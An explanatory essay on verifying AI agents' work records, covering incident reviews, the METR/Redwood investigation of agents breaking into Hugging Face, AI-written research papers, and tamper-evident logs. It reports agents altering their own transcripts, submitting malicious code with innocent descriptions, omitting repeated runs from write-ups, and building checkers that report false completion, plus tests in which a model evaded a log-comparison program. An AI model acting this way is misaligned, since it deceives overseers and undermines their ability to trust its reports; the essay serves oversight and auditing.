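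*Cloud-OpsBench* (Lyu, 2026) tested 11 models on 754 faults in two online applications. The models could investigate with ordinary diagnostic tools. The best accuracy was 78% on one application and 68% on the other.

The test also checked whether a model had collected the evidence needed to confirm its answer. OpenAI's GPT-5 named the right cause without that evidence in 33.1% of cases on the first application and 29.4% on the second. No model was right in more than 78% of cases on the first or 68% on the second, so at least two in five of GPT-5's correct answers on each application lacked the needed evidence. Newer models may investigate more thoroughly, but higher accuracy alone wouldn't show that they do.

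A correct guess is often good enough during an outage. If an engineer restarts the suspected component and the service recovers, she can investigate later. But the same guess may appear as a finding in the incident review, and a later reviewer will assume that someone traced the failure. This resembles unperformed reasoning, except that the missing step is the investigation.

Models do worse when they have only a written account to work from. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026) tested models on inferring causes from incident reports and found that they often made up plausible causes or gave vague ones. In one case, users couldn't upload files because of a configuration change in a load balancer, which distributes traffic between servers. The model correctly identified file uploads as the affected feature, but blamed a "backend service, API, or database" problem.

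That answer still scored well on two standard measures of text similarity. Incident reports often have the form "A happened because of B", so a model can get much of the score by repeating A, which it already had. A manager skimming a draft could also be misled, because a correct description of the symptoms makes the stated cause look better researched than it is.

### Timelines and causes

The timeline is the safest part of a review to hand to AI, provided each entry links to the machine record behind it. If the draft gives 14:02 as the time of the first alert, anyone can open the alert and check the time.

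Chat messages need more care, because their timestamps show when someone wrote something, not whether it was true. Suppose a developer at the shop writes "probably the payment company" at 14:10, and a colleague finds the setting the agent had changed at 14:25. A draft might read "14:10: payment company outage identified", which gives the correct time of the message but reports an outage that never happened. AI scribes made a similar error when a clinician suggested a splint and immediately withdrew the suggestion.

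A timeline can also start too late. An accurate account of the nine seconds at PocketOS would leave out the day someone created a token with too much access, and Railway's much older decision to let one route delete data immediately. An investigator would add these events only after suspecting that they matter.

Causes and lessons are judgments, so timestamps can't confirm them. Crane blamed Cursor, Railway and the design of the backups, while the agent blamed itself. All of these contributed, and removing any one of several would have prevented the loss or made it smaller. The cause the review emphasizes will depend partly on what the team can change. An AI tool can help by suggesting possible causes, especially if it lists the evidence for each and what would rule it out, but someone who knows the system has to choose between them.

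### Whether a team should write its own review

The best objection to AI-drafted reviews is that a team learns by writing them. Suppose two of the shop's developers are writing an explanation of the checkout failure. One assumed that the agent needed approval to change settings, and the other knew that it didn't. Neither had mentioned this in the chat, so a tool working from the chat would miss it. The developers might miss it too if they only had to approve a polished draft.

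Supporters of AI drafts can reply that many incidents would otherwise get no review. A busy team writes up the outage that made customers angry and forgets the 20-minute failure on a Sunday night, even when both had the same cause. Without an AI draft, the team's record of the Sunday failure would be a few chat messages that nobody will read again.

AI drafts can uncover more problems when they add to a team's own reviews than when they replace them. As an invented example, suppose a team has 40 incidents a year and time to review ten properly. It finds a problem worth fixing in 60% of those reviews, or six problems. If AI drafts cover the other 30 incidents and identify a problem in 20% of them, they add six more, for 12 in total. If the team uses AI drafts for all 40 incidents, it finds only eight. That is still more than six, but the team also loses what its members would have learned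 from each other.

Many of the drafts that find nothing useful would probably still name a cause, and a wrong cause can be worse than a blank because it makes people stop looking. The benchmarks measure whether a model finds the right cause, not how much a team will learn from the review. As with clinical notes, both sides of the argument about learning are plausible, but there are few measurements.

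It would be sensible to use AI drafts for incidents that nobody would otherwise review, and to have people write the causes and lessons for serious ones. The people involved could write their own accounts before reading a draft, as with police reports on the use of force. The shop's two developers would then have a fair chance of discovering that they disagree.

Tickets need the same care because people often read them without the review. A ticket that says only "add a rule against deleting databases" implies that someone has confirmed the agent's explanation. If it also says "cause unconfirmed, based on the agent's own account", a programmer who picks it up six months later will know to check the log first.

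## AI models reading and writing the evidence about AI models

The conversations behind the Replit and PocketOS incidents were short enough for one person to read. Other incidents leave far more text, and investigators now have AI models do much of the reading. Models also write papers about their own experiments, and AI companies use them to repair the tests those same models have to pass. In each case, a flaw in the model may affect both its work and the evidence about it.

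### Three people and 1,300 transcripts

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running through a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let three outside investigators examine the incident, two from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their findings and, at unusual length, their methods and possible errors.

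The investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices to examine about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (pieces of words). At an assumed average of 3 million tokens, one transcript would take about 150 hours to read, and all the transcripts would take a full-time reader almost 100 years.

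They therefore gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, using about $400,000 in free credits from the company. Copies of the model searched every transcript for a particular kind of behavior, such as deceiving people, and rated each example for importance. Other copies studied the top-rated examples and a random selection of the rest, then wrote up the results. The investigators call these analysis agents "often-unreliable", but say they could not have done the work in the time available without them.

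GPT-5.6 Sol was also under investigation. About 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of it, and nearly all the others were copies of an unreleased research model. A month earlier, METR (2026) had reported a higher rate of detected cheating for GPT-5.6 Sol than for any other public model it had tested with its standard software. The investigators may have had little choice but to use it, since using another company's model would presumably have meant sending OpenAI's confidential transcripts to a competitor.

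### How the investigators found the gaps

Each message between agents should appear in both the message dump and the sender's transcript. To check for missing transcripts, the investigators drew random messages from the dump and had an analysis agent look for each sender among the transcripts. If it could not find many of the senders, many transcripts were missing.

| Visit (2026) | Transcripts available | Sampled messages traced to a sender |
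|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | About 80, then about 285 | Not yet tested |
| August 5–6 | About 285 | 3 of the 15 that concerned the attack |
| August 15–16 | About 1,300 | 99 of 100 |

OpenAI had chosen the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in. After the second visit, it repeated the tracing test on a larger sample and estimated that those transcripts held only about 30% of the relevant activity. It then collected a fuller set with a simpler search and invited the investigators back. METR estimates that the final set covers a little over 90% of what the agents did on the main message board.

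The tracing agent made mistakes too. When OpenAI searched more carefully for the senders of the 15 messages from the second visit, it found six, so the agent had missed at least half of those it could have found. In this case the error did little harm, because it made the data look less complete than it was and encouraged the investigators to ask for more.

The investigators did not learn until their third visit that the agents had altered parts of some transcripts. An earlier search for deception had missed this. A new search for alterations found them in 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, but missed several cases already known from other evidence, so 96 is a minimum. All the alterations they found were small and obvious, but subtler ones would have been harder to find.

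### An analyst that was too charitable

Some of the analysis agents' errors were ordinary. One agent left a large amount of data out of a figure, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

A more worrying problem was that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with an innocent-looking description, and the analysis agent's write-up did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked another analysis agent to review the case, it did worse, suggesting that the first might have overstated the problem because the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

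The investigators saw no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them, but they aren't confident they would have detected it. A simpler explanation for its errors is that a model reading millions of tokens of one agent's reasoning sees events mostly as that agent described them. People can make the same mistake, though METR thinks a reasonable researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors.

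The analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages, so the investigators could not check everything by hand. They ran 12 searches across the full set of transcripts but did not have time to absorb much of the analysis from three of them, including one about agents evading security checks.

### Who set the scope

OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered, June 26 to July 13. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. The agreement excluded the agents' earlier misbehavior during training, their later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, and the quality of OpenAI's response. The investigators could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves.

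OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, except a general description of the scope and terms. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. It stands by those conclusions, but admits that it didn't want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some judgment calls during drafting and redaction.

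If investigators describe their incentives, readers can allow for them, but readers still can't know which questions a less constrained team would have asked. According to The Decoder, METR had already called for AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth.

Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI published its own 37-page account on the same day as the investigators' 91-page one. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the outside assessment informed its own analysis, and that advisers including the security firm CrowdStrike validated key findings. Agreement between the two reports is weaker evidence than it looks, because both teams used OpenAI's data and OpenAI had learned from the investigators' work. The investigators neither saw OpenAI's report before it was published nor checked its claims.

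### Models that write up their own experiments

When an agent runs an experiment and writes the paper about it, the paper is also a record used to oversee the agent. People deciding whether to use the result will probably start with the paper, and many will not open the logs.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours on GPUs, the chips used to train AI models, and no internet access. Each had to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen. By a generous measure, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's improvement. The figure fell to 15% after adjusting for how much the method slowed training and excluding gains that broke the task's limits. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance.

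Both write-ups made the work look better than it was. The models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which can make a useless method look useful by luck. Suppose a useless method scores 50 on average, with a standard deviation of one point between runs. The best of ten runs will score about 51.5 on average. A reader who knows there were ten runs can allow for this, but GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up didn't mention the repeats, and Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing. In its transcript, Fable 5 had described the repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model).

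The write-ups also gave detailed descriptions of methods that did little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. Owen and Bye say none of this was directly untrue. A tool that compared each claim with the log might therefore pass both write-ups, since the problem was mostly what they left out.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, found more honest reporting but no better research. For each of two unpublished papers, they gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the paper's central question, six days, $3,000 in model credits and additional GPU time. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would a conference submission. One got 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

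The researchers reviewed the agents' logs and code and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments in the papers to tell a better story. They also found five cases in which helper agents had invented or misreported results. The main agent, which had been told to double-check the helpers' work, caught all five before the final draft. This is encouraging, but the researchers may have missed other cases.

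The papers reported accurate numbers but were still unreliable. In one, the agent tried a few signals inside a model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signals would. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed it, called this a "huge leap". The other reviewer, David Africa, found the writing so heavily hedged that it often obscured what the agent had done.

Both agents also sought AI reviews of their drafts. A helper that saw only the finished paper never recommended acceptance, but its usual verdict, "weak reject", was more favorable than the human verdicts. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, a free outside tool, recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited this in their final reports. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) concludes that the Stanford tool cannot be trusted on its own. The study found further kinds of failure when reviewers could also see the materials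 behind a paper.

Two papers are a small sample, and the human graders knew that AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. They released the reviews and one project's detailed logs so that others could check their interpretation.

A larger test produced much worse results. For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected 15 research problems, nearly all from scientists at US national laboratories, and had nine agents write a paper on each. An AI judge compared the 135 papers with their code and logs, using conditions the scientists had set. No paper met all the conditions, and 114 failed the integrity check. The text did not match the code in 90 papers, the reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence in 85, and 68 claimed work the agent hadn't completed.

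A paper passed the integrity check only if it satisfied every item. If 90% of the items had been enough, 104 papers would still have failed, so the strictness of the standard matters much less here than it did for medical notes. Results varied widely among the agents. GPT-6 Astra passed on 11 of its 15 papers, while six of the nine agents passed on none.

Both studies tested Claude Opus 4.8. Kirgis and colleagues found no misreported results in its two final papers, but in the larger test all 15 of its papers failed the integrity check, and 12 contained numbers that contradicted the evidence. The instruction to double-check may have helped. The studies also used different criteria: Kirgis and colleagues looked for misrepresentation, while the larger test counted careless mismatches too. Whatever the reason for the difference, a model's good record in one setting is a poor reason to skip checking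 its logs elsewhere.

### Models that help to test themselves

AI companies test a new model before releasing it and publish many of the results in a document called a system card. The testing software has bugs, and the model being tested may be the best tool available for fixing them. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had used the model extensively to debug the software used to evaluate it and to analyze results under time pressure. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model (one with aims its developer did not intend) could influence the tools that measure it, but did not consider this a significant risk for Opus 4.6.

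A model can make a safety test worse even if it has no bad aims. Suppose a test marks 30 of a model's 500 answers as harmful. The model decides that the grading program was wrong about 20 of them and rewrites the program. The harmful share falls from 6% to 2%, and the model notes that it fixed some false alarms. If the model was right, the test is now better. But if it misunderstands what counts as harmful, it gave harmful answers because of that misunderstanding and then, for the same reason, changed the test so that it no longer counts them.

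Lee and colleagues found an example in research conducted by Claude Fable 5. The agent planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but the script that launched its experiments included only one of the settings. It then wrote a program to check that every experiment had finished, using the list of experiments in the script. The checker reported 41 of 41 complete, although four planned experiments had never started, and the agent kept relying on it in later reviews. A checker that used the original plan would have found the gap.

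System cards don't always disclose a model's involvement, so a reader can't assume that no model played a part just because the card doesn't mention one. OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to train a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and had saved researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the 81-page system card doesn't mention this. The example concerns help with training, not with safety tests.

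Outside testing avoids part of the problem. Before GPT-5.6 Sol came out, METR ran its own software tasks on the model, so those results did not depend on OpenAI's testing tools. OpenAI gave METR access to the final model and its raw reasoning, and answered a questionnaire about key claims. However, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published summary. METR also says its main measurement depended heavily on how it detected and treated the model's attempts to cheat.

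An outside test can show that a company's score is too high, but not which of the company's own tests the model repaired. To show that, the company would have to publish what the model changed, who reviewed the changes, and the scores before and after.

### Checking an AI reader

There is so much evidence that most of it would go unread without AI readers. The loss of independence still matters, but investigators can partly make up for it in three ways, each of which catches different errors.

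One option is to use a model from a different family, usually one made by another company. Suppose two models each miss 20% of the examples in a set of logs. By the formula from Ghanem and Al-Bander, both models will miss the same example 4% of the time if their misses are unrelated, 12% if the correlation is 0.5, and 18% if it is 0.9. The two charitable readings of the malicious code change suggest that two copies of one model might well be near 18%. These correlations are invented, and it would be useful to measure the real ones.

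Using a judge from a different model family also helps avoid favoritism. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that models preferred their own output to better human work. In the test by Lee and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra was both the judge and one of the nine agents tested, and it came first. It agreed with scientists on all 41 of their judgments about whether papers had met their goals. But other models had written those papers, so this comparison can't show whether GPT-6 Astra was lenient with its own papers.

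Lee and colleagues also tried Claude Opus 5.5 as a judge. Each judge graded the same 52 papers four times. GPT-6 Astra gave the same overall grade every time for 86.5% of the papers, compared with 57.7% for Claude Opus 5.5. So two models may disagree simply because one of them is inconsistent. Disagreement is still useful because it gives people a short list of places to look. Agreement is less informative where all models are weak. For example, the automated checkers that Fox and colleagues tried on medical notes were all poor at noticing omissions.

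Human spot checks can catch errors that every model makes, but which errors they catch depends on how people choose what to read. The METR and Redwood investigators mostly read passages that their analysis agents had picked out, along with some random ones. Reading the picked passages reveals false alarms and bad summaries, but finding what the agents overlooked requires random passages or evidence from elsewhere.

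Random checks often miss rare events. If 13 of the 1,300 transcripts contained some dangerous behavior, a random sample of 100 would include none of them about 35% of the time. Reading those 100 transcripts would take 15,000 hours at the speed assumed earlier. People can use spot checks to estimate how often an AI reader gets common things wrong, but not to establish that something rare never happened.

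Planted cases are the most direct way to measure what a model misses when it reads logs. An investigator adds known examples to the logs before the model starts, then counts how many it reports. Suppose the investigator plants 50 altered passages and the model finds 40. Its detection rate is 80%, give or take about 11 percentage points. If the model also finds 96 real alterations, the true number is probably around 120. Without the planted cases, the investigator would know only that there were at least 96.

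The transcripts didn't record when each action happened, so the investigators estimated the times from moments when an agent had seen a clock. They tested this method in a similar way, by hiding known times and trying to predict them. Half the estimates were within about 12 seconds, but the worst was about nine hours off. METR notes that this test favored stretches with many clock readings, where estimating is easiest. Tests with planted cases can also favor easy examples, and a model that finds 80% of obvious ones may find far fewer subtle ones.

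Planted passages are also a good test of whether the model read everything. Smyth and colleagues used planted defects to measure what coding agents missed when they skipped files. An investigator could put one planted passage at a random point in each long transcript to see whether the AI reader got that far. A person or a different model should write the passages, since the AI reader is unlikely to think of the kinds of example it tends to overlook.

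## Logs kept outside the agent, and reports tied to them

The investigators at OpenAI could tell that transcripts were missing because the agents' messages existed in two places. Most companies that use agents have only one log, written by the software that runs the agent. In 2026 several research groups proposed adding a record that neither the agent nor that software can change, and linking each statement in an agent's report to the evidence for it.

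### Who writes the log

The software that runs an agent, called its *harness*, passes messages between the model and the computer, carries out the model's commands and writes the execution log. The harness can make errors in this log even if the agent can't edit it.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, found that SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, leaves some of the model's replies out of its logs. SWE-agent accepts one command per reply. If the model sends more, SWE-agent rejects the reply and asks for a single command, but logs neither the reply nor the rejection. Rejected replies were missing from the logs of 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5. The rejected commands never ran, so the log is still right about what happened to the files. But if one of them would have deleted a customer database, someone reviewing the log later wouldn't know that the agent had tried.

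The researchers also had AI models audit the source code of 16 agent frameworks. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the harness. Three kept an append-only log, which accepts new entries without allowing changes to old ones, but the harness wrote that log too.

This is a small problem for the studies of coding agents' reports. To conclude that an agent ran no tests because its log showed none, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had to assume that the harness logs every command. That assumption is probably safe, since nearly all the misleading logs that Dai and colleagues found came from SWE-agent, and most SWE-chat sessions used Claude Code. But Claude Code wasn't one of the five harnesses that Dai and colleagues ran.

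### A second record

Any harness has to send requests to the model and act on the computer. Dai and colleagues put recorders at both points. The first logs every request and reply, and the second logs every program that starts and every file that changes. The harness doesn't have permission to write to the second log, which they call a ledger. In the runs with GPT-5.5, the harness could reach the model only through the first recorder.

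A program then compares the two records. Anything found only in the ledger is an omission, and anything found only in the harness's log is an invention or an alteration.

To test this, the researchers fixed the comparison rules before the runs, then altered 66 logs in one place each. The program found 64 of the alterations. It raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs, although it reported SWE-agent's real gaps in 15 of them. In an earlier test, the program found 109 of 115 alterations, but with only the exceptions planned in advance, it would also have flagged 37 of 115 unaltered logs. A team that connects a new harness can therefore expect to spend some time removing false alarms.

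The researchers also gave an AI model the comparison rules and asked it to add false text that the program would miss. All 65 attempts with newly written text failed, but all 35 that reused a genuine sentence from the same log succeeded, because the program checked only whether the sentence had ever occurred. A harness could have used this trick to copy a truthful "all tests pass" from the morning to the end of the afternoon. A one-line fix that let each genuine sentence count only once stopped the next 50 attempts.

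In the hardest case, the harness changed a failed test result to a pass before either the model or the log received it, so the ledger's record of messages to the model contained the false result. The other recorder had logged the test program's exit code, a number that indicates success or failure. That code exposed the change in all 11 affected runs.

The ledger holds only the exit code of an agent's last command, because that command's output never goes back to the model. The company that runs the ledger could also rewrite it. To check for this, the researchers retrieved the model provider's copies of all 708 calls in the GPT-5.5 runs, and every one matched the ledger. No task lasted more than seven minutes, so nobody yet knows how well the method works on an agent that runs for a week.

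### What a hash chain proves

Many proposals protect a log with a *hash chain*. A hash function turns any text into a short code, and a change of one letter produces a completely different code. With a good function, nobody can in practice find a second text with the same code. In a chain, each entry's code also depends on the code before it:

h(i) = H(h(i − 1), entry i)

Here H is the hash function, h(i) is the code stored with entry i, and h(0) is a fixed starting value. Suppose the online shop's log has three entries, and someone later changes the first from "2 tests failed" to "all tests passed". The codes below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

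| Entry | Original code | Code after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Ran the tests: 2 failed | 4f1a | b07c |
| 2. Edited the tax file | 92de | 1e55 |
| 3. Published the new version | c3b8 | 70fa |

If the person changes only the text, anyone who recalculates the first code gets b07c instead of the logged 4f1a and knows that something is wrong. If the person also replaces the first code, the second no longer matches. To hide the change, they have to recalculate all three codes, which takes a computer almost no time. The altered log is then consistent, and only someone who kept the original last code, c3b8, outside the log can detect the change.

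*BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for AI agents that design DNA, acknowledges this weakness in its own log and adds that deleting the last few entries leaves a shorter chain that is still valid. An outside copy of the last code and the number of entries would expose both kinds of tampering. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that controls what agents may do, lets operators put the last code in outside storage that doesn't allow changes. The method long predates AI agents, and *NovaFabric* (2026) traces it to Haber and Stornetta, who linked hashes to prove when a document existed.

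A hash chain can't prove that an entry was true when the harness wrote it, or that the harness recorded everything. Dai and colleagues added a chain to a coding harness called aider, then made it omit the model's reply in 14 runs and add an invented sentence in 14 others. The chain passed its check in all 28 runs, but comparing the log with the ledger revealed every omission and invention. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), another tamper-evident log, lists completeness among its non-goals. If a vendor advertises "tamper-proof logs", a buyer should ask what other record they can be compared with.

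### Checking one claim against three records

Zhao and colleagues (2026) give a hypothetical example of such a comparison in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*. A firm states that a person approves every external email its agent sends. To make this checkable, the researchers first restate it as a claim that, before the agent sent any email with an attachment outside the firm in March, a signed-in person had approved the recipient and the attachment. The evidence comes from the agent's log, an authorization server's record of approvals, and a mail gateway's record of everything that leaves the firm.

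For one email, all three records agree. For another, the agent's log shows that a user clicked "confirm" in the chat window, but the authorization server has no record of approval. If the server's records are complete, this email alone proves the firm's statement false. In a third case, the agent's log has valid signatures and lists three emails, but the gateway recorded four. People also use the agent's email account, so the agent may not have sent the fourth, and Zhao and colleagues leave that question undecided. An auditor should also report "undecidable" when the relevant log has been lost, because a missing record of approval doesn't prove that nobody approved.

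An auditor could refute the statement by finding one unapproved email, but to confirm it they would have to match every email in March to an approval and show that no email could have bypassed the gateway. A firm that wants to make such a statement honestly must therefore set up the second record before the agent starts work.

### Linking each claim to its evidence

A complete log is not much use to a developer who has two minutes to read a report, so several systems attach the evidence to each claim in the report.

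If an agent writes "I edited the tax file", software can link the sentence to the edit. "All tests pass" is harder to link because it describes a result. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, who found that 32% of the claims they extracted were about results, argue that such a claim needs a link to the action that verified it. A link to the edit that was supposed to make the tests pass would show only that the agent tried. A useful link would give the test command, its exit code and the version of the code it ran on, so that the developer could see whether the agent had changed the code since. If no such run exists, the interface could mark the claim as unverified.

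*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) presents a system that shows these links as a graph. (The system is unrelated to the ledger in *Hearsay*.) Ordinary software copies the session's records unchanged. An AI model then groups them into steps and labels the connections, for example that a test checked a change or that a result supports a claim. A reviewer can start from a claim and work back to the original records.

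In one of Kim and colleagues' two examples, an agent added a function to NetworkX, a programming library. After the tests passed, the agent found that it hadn't handled one kind of bad input, so it fixed that and added another test. In its final report, the agent mentioned one passing run, while the graph showed which run had checked which behavior. The researchers didn't test whether reviewers find more errors with the graph. The AI model could also link a claim to the wrong record, such as "all tests pass" to a text search, so a reviewer still has to open the record.

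Some checks don't need AI. Yin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents*, propose storing each scientific claim as its own record, together with the exact value that supports it. If a draft paper claims an improvement of 4.2 percentage points and the experiment's results show less, an ordinary program can compare the numbers and mark the claim as unsupported.

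Links from claims to evidence can't reveal what a report leaves out, because an omission has no sentence to link. Yin and colleagues propose also logging rejected results, which would partly address this. A reader could then list the failed experiments that a paper never mentions, such as the repeated training runs that GPT-5.6 Sol left out of its write-up. The proposal has not yet been tested.

In *TRACER*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) had an agent record its evidence as it wrote. The agent answers questions about images, using tools that read text, count objects and search. With each sentence, it names the tool result it relied on and states whether the sentence quotes that result, summarizes it or draws an inference from it. During training, even a correct answer earned no reward if any of these citations failed a check. This stage of training raised the share of traceable citations from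 77.5% to 93.6%, by the researchers' measure, and the share of correct answers from 73.6% to 78.2%.

An agent that writes its own citations could cite something it never used. When Yu and colleagues built their training examples, they tested for this by removing the cited evidence and running the question again. If nothing changed, they discarded the example. This is a good test that reviewers could also use on reports, though it would be slow. But AI models wrote and checked the examples, and the test questions came from those same examples, so the 93.6% may be somewhat too high.

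### Standards for agents' logs

Auditors could compare agents more easily if the agents' logs recorded the same things. According to Zhao and colleagues, the main logging standards were still drafts in September 2026. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging, had reached its final draft, and a European one, prEN 18229-1, was awaiting approval.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, had a working draft on agents' identities and permissions. The draft requires tamper-evident audit records and specifies that a click on "confirm" in an agent's interface isn't authorization by itself. The seven fields it requires at minimum include the action the agent requested but not the details that determine the action's effect, so a log could meet the minimum by recording that the agent sent an email without recording to whom.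 OWASP, a software security organization, does recommend recording such details in its guidance.

Zhao and colleagues want standards to require a second, named record-keeper for every type of action with serious consequences. None of the draft standards they examined specifies which records would settle a given claim. Yin and colleagues propose building on OpenTelemetry, a common format for logging what software does that many developers already use. It can record which model and tool calls occurred and when, but not which of them supports a given sentence in the report.

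### Do people check better with better records?

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 participants, of people checking a web-browsing agent. In the first, participants used the agent's ordinary display, which describes each step and shows screenshots. Ten of 12 attempts to work out whether a family would save money with annual aquarium passes ended in a wrong answer. In six, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price because it couldn't find the real one, and only three participants noticed.

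The second study compared three ways of summarizing the agent's work. Participants recognized 39% of wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when shown a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. This comparison is rough because the tasks differed between the designs. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable.

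For the last study, the researchers linked the checklist to the agent's steps and screenshots. Participants made 48 judgments with each interface, and got 37 right with the new one and 35 with the ordinary one. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either interface, so the whole gain came from accepting two more right answers. They found errors faster with the new interface, but when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was higher, at 4.82 out of 7 compared with 3.64.

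The checklist may have caused some of that confidence. The researchers prepared it by hand from the agent's account, so it showed a green check mark even when the agent had wrongly reported meeting a requirement. An interface that took its check marks from an independent log might do better, but Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues didn't test one.

In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) showed people the web pages the agent had relied on, with its searches and filters still applied. The fourteen participants took an average of 130 seconds per correctly completed task, compared with 168 seconds when they had only the answer, source links and the list of steps. With the pages, they gave the right answer in 46 of 56 trials rather than 42, and when the agent was wrong, they corrected it in 19 of 28 trials rather than 17. These gains in accuracy could easily be due to chance, unlike the rise in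 participants' confidence from 4.82 to 6.05 out of 7.

Both interfaces saved time and made people more confident, but did not clearly make them more accurate. Saving time helps because people who can check quickly may check more often. The extra confidence is worrying if it leads them to stop checking.

Software is probably better suited than people to comparing records. When Dai and colleagues gave volunteers the harness's logs without the ledger, the volunteers had nothing to compare the logs with, and their majority verdict flagged only 37% of altered logs and 10% of unaltered ones. A program that has both records can list where they differ, and a person can then work out what the differences mean.

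### The cost of keeping everything

Storing text logs is a fairly small burden. The ledger needed to hold 1.08 times as much data as the logs it checked, but it took up 2.78 times as much because two harnesses rewrote their whole log at every step and the recorder kept each version. Reading logs is a bigger burden than storing them. Zhang and colleagues found that only about three of the 12 steps in a typical web task mattered for checking the answer.

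Privacy is harder to deal with. A record of everything an agent sends to a model may include customers' addresses and any passwords in the files it opened. A recording of a medical visit is the best evidence of what the patient said, but it is also among the most sensitive things a clinic could hold. If the clinic deletes the audio when the doctor signs the note, hackers can't steal it later, but nobody can check what the scribe left out either.

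The clinic could keep recordings long enough for patients to read their notes and object, perhaps two months. It could also keep a small random sample for longer, with patients' consent, to measure how often its notes are wrong. If it kept 300 recordings from 10,000 visits a year, it would still delete 97% of them. The sample wouldn't help a patient whose recording had been deleted.

Deleting sensitive content doesn't have to break a hash chain. *aiAuthZ* stores the content of each entry separately in encrypted form and includes only a hash of it in the chain, so the chain still passes its check after the operator erases the content. A clinic using this method could delete a recording and still prove that it had existed and which draft came from it, but not what anyone had said. If the patient had kept an exact copy, the hash could confirm that it was genuine.

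### What a log can't show about a person

In the example of the firm's emails, the authorization server can show that someone signed in to an employee's account and approved an attachment, but no extra record would show what that person understood about it.

A reviewer can learn a little more from a log of how long someone had a page open. Suppose a doctor approves a 400-word note four seconds after opening it. At 240 words a minute, reading it would take about 100 seconds, so she almost certainly didn't read it all. If she approves it after four minutes, she may have read every line or spent some of that time on something else, such as a phone call. If the note says she considered a blood clot and ruled it out, even proof that she read that sentence wouldn't show that she had thought about a clot while the patient was in the room.

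## Rules on who makes, signs and keeps a record

A log can't show what a signer was thinking, so regulators rely mostly on rules about how people make, sign and keep records. Drug makers and auditors were subject to such rules long before AI could draft records, because inspectors had to use files written by the people they were inspecting. The European Union has since added rules for AI systems.

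### Five words from drug manufacturing

A drug factory records each step in making a batch, and inspectors judge these records by a list of qualities known as ALCOA. *EU-GMP Chapter 4 Revision*, from the consultancy GxP-CC, explains that the letters stand for attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate.

Suppose a technician mixing an ointment has to read the tank's temperature and check by eye whether the mixture is smooth. An AI assistant drafts the entry from the tank's sensor and her dictation: "10:15, 71°C, mixture inspected and smooth." She signs it, but she never looked at the mixture or dictated anything about it. The assistant added "mixture inspected and smooth" because such entries usually contain those words.

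| Word | What an inspector wants to know | The drafted entry |
|---|---|---|
| Attributable | Who did the step, and who recorded it? | Fails, because it carries only her name |
| Legible | Can people read it now and years later? | Passes |
| Contemporaneous | Did someone record the step as it happened? | Passes for the temperature, fails for the inspection |
| Original | Is this the first record of the facts? | Fails, because the sensor data and dictation came first |
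| Accurate | Is it true? | Right about the temperature, false about the inspection |

The factory could fix two of these failures by marking the words the assistant wrote and keeping the sensor data and the dictation. An inspector could then see that the technician never mentioned the mixture. But the technician might have looked at it without saying so, and by the time anyone asks, the ointment will be in tubes and it will be too late to check. A draft revision of the EU's rules on documentation adds more words to the list, including "complete", which covers omissions.

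People faked contemporaneous records before AI could help them do it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2023) reported in a letter to a sunscreen maker that the company's owner and a consultant had backdated review steps on production records. A tool that can write a plausible entry for any step at any time would make this easier. Software could make backdating harder by adding a timestamp that the author can't change.

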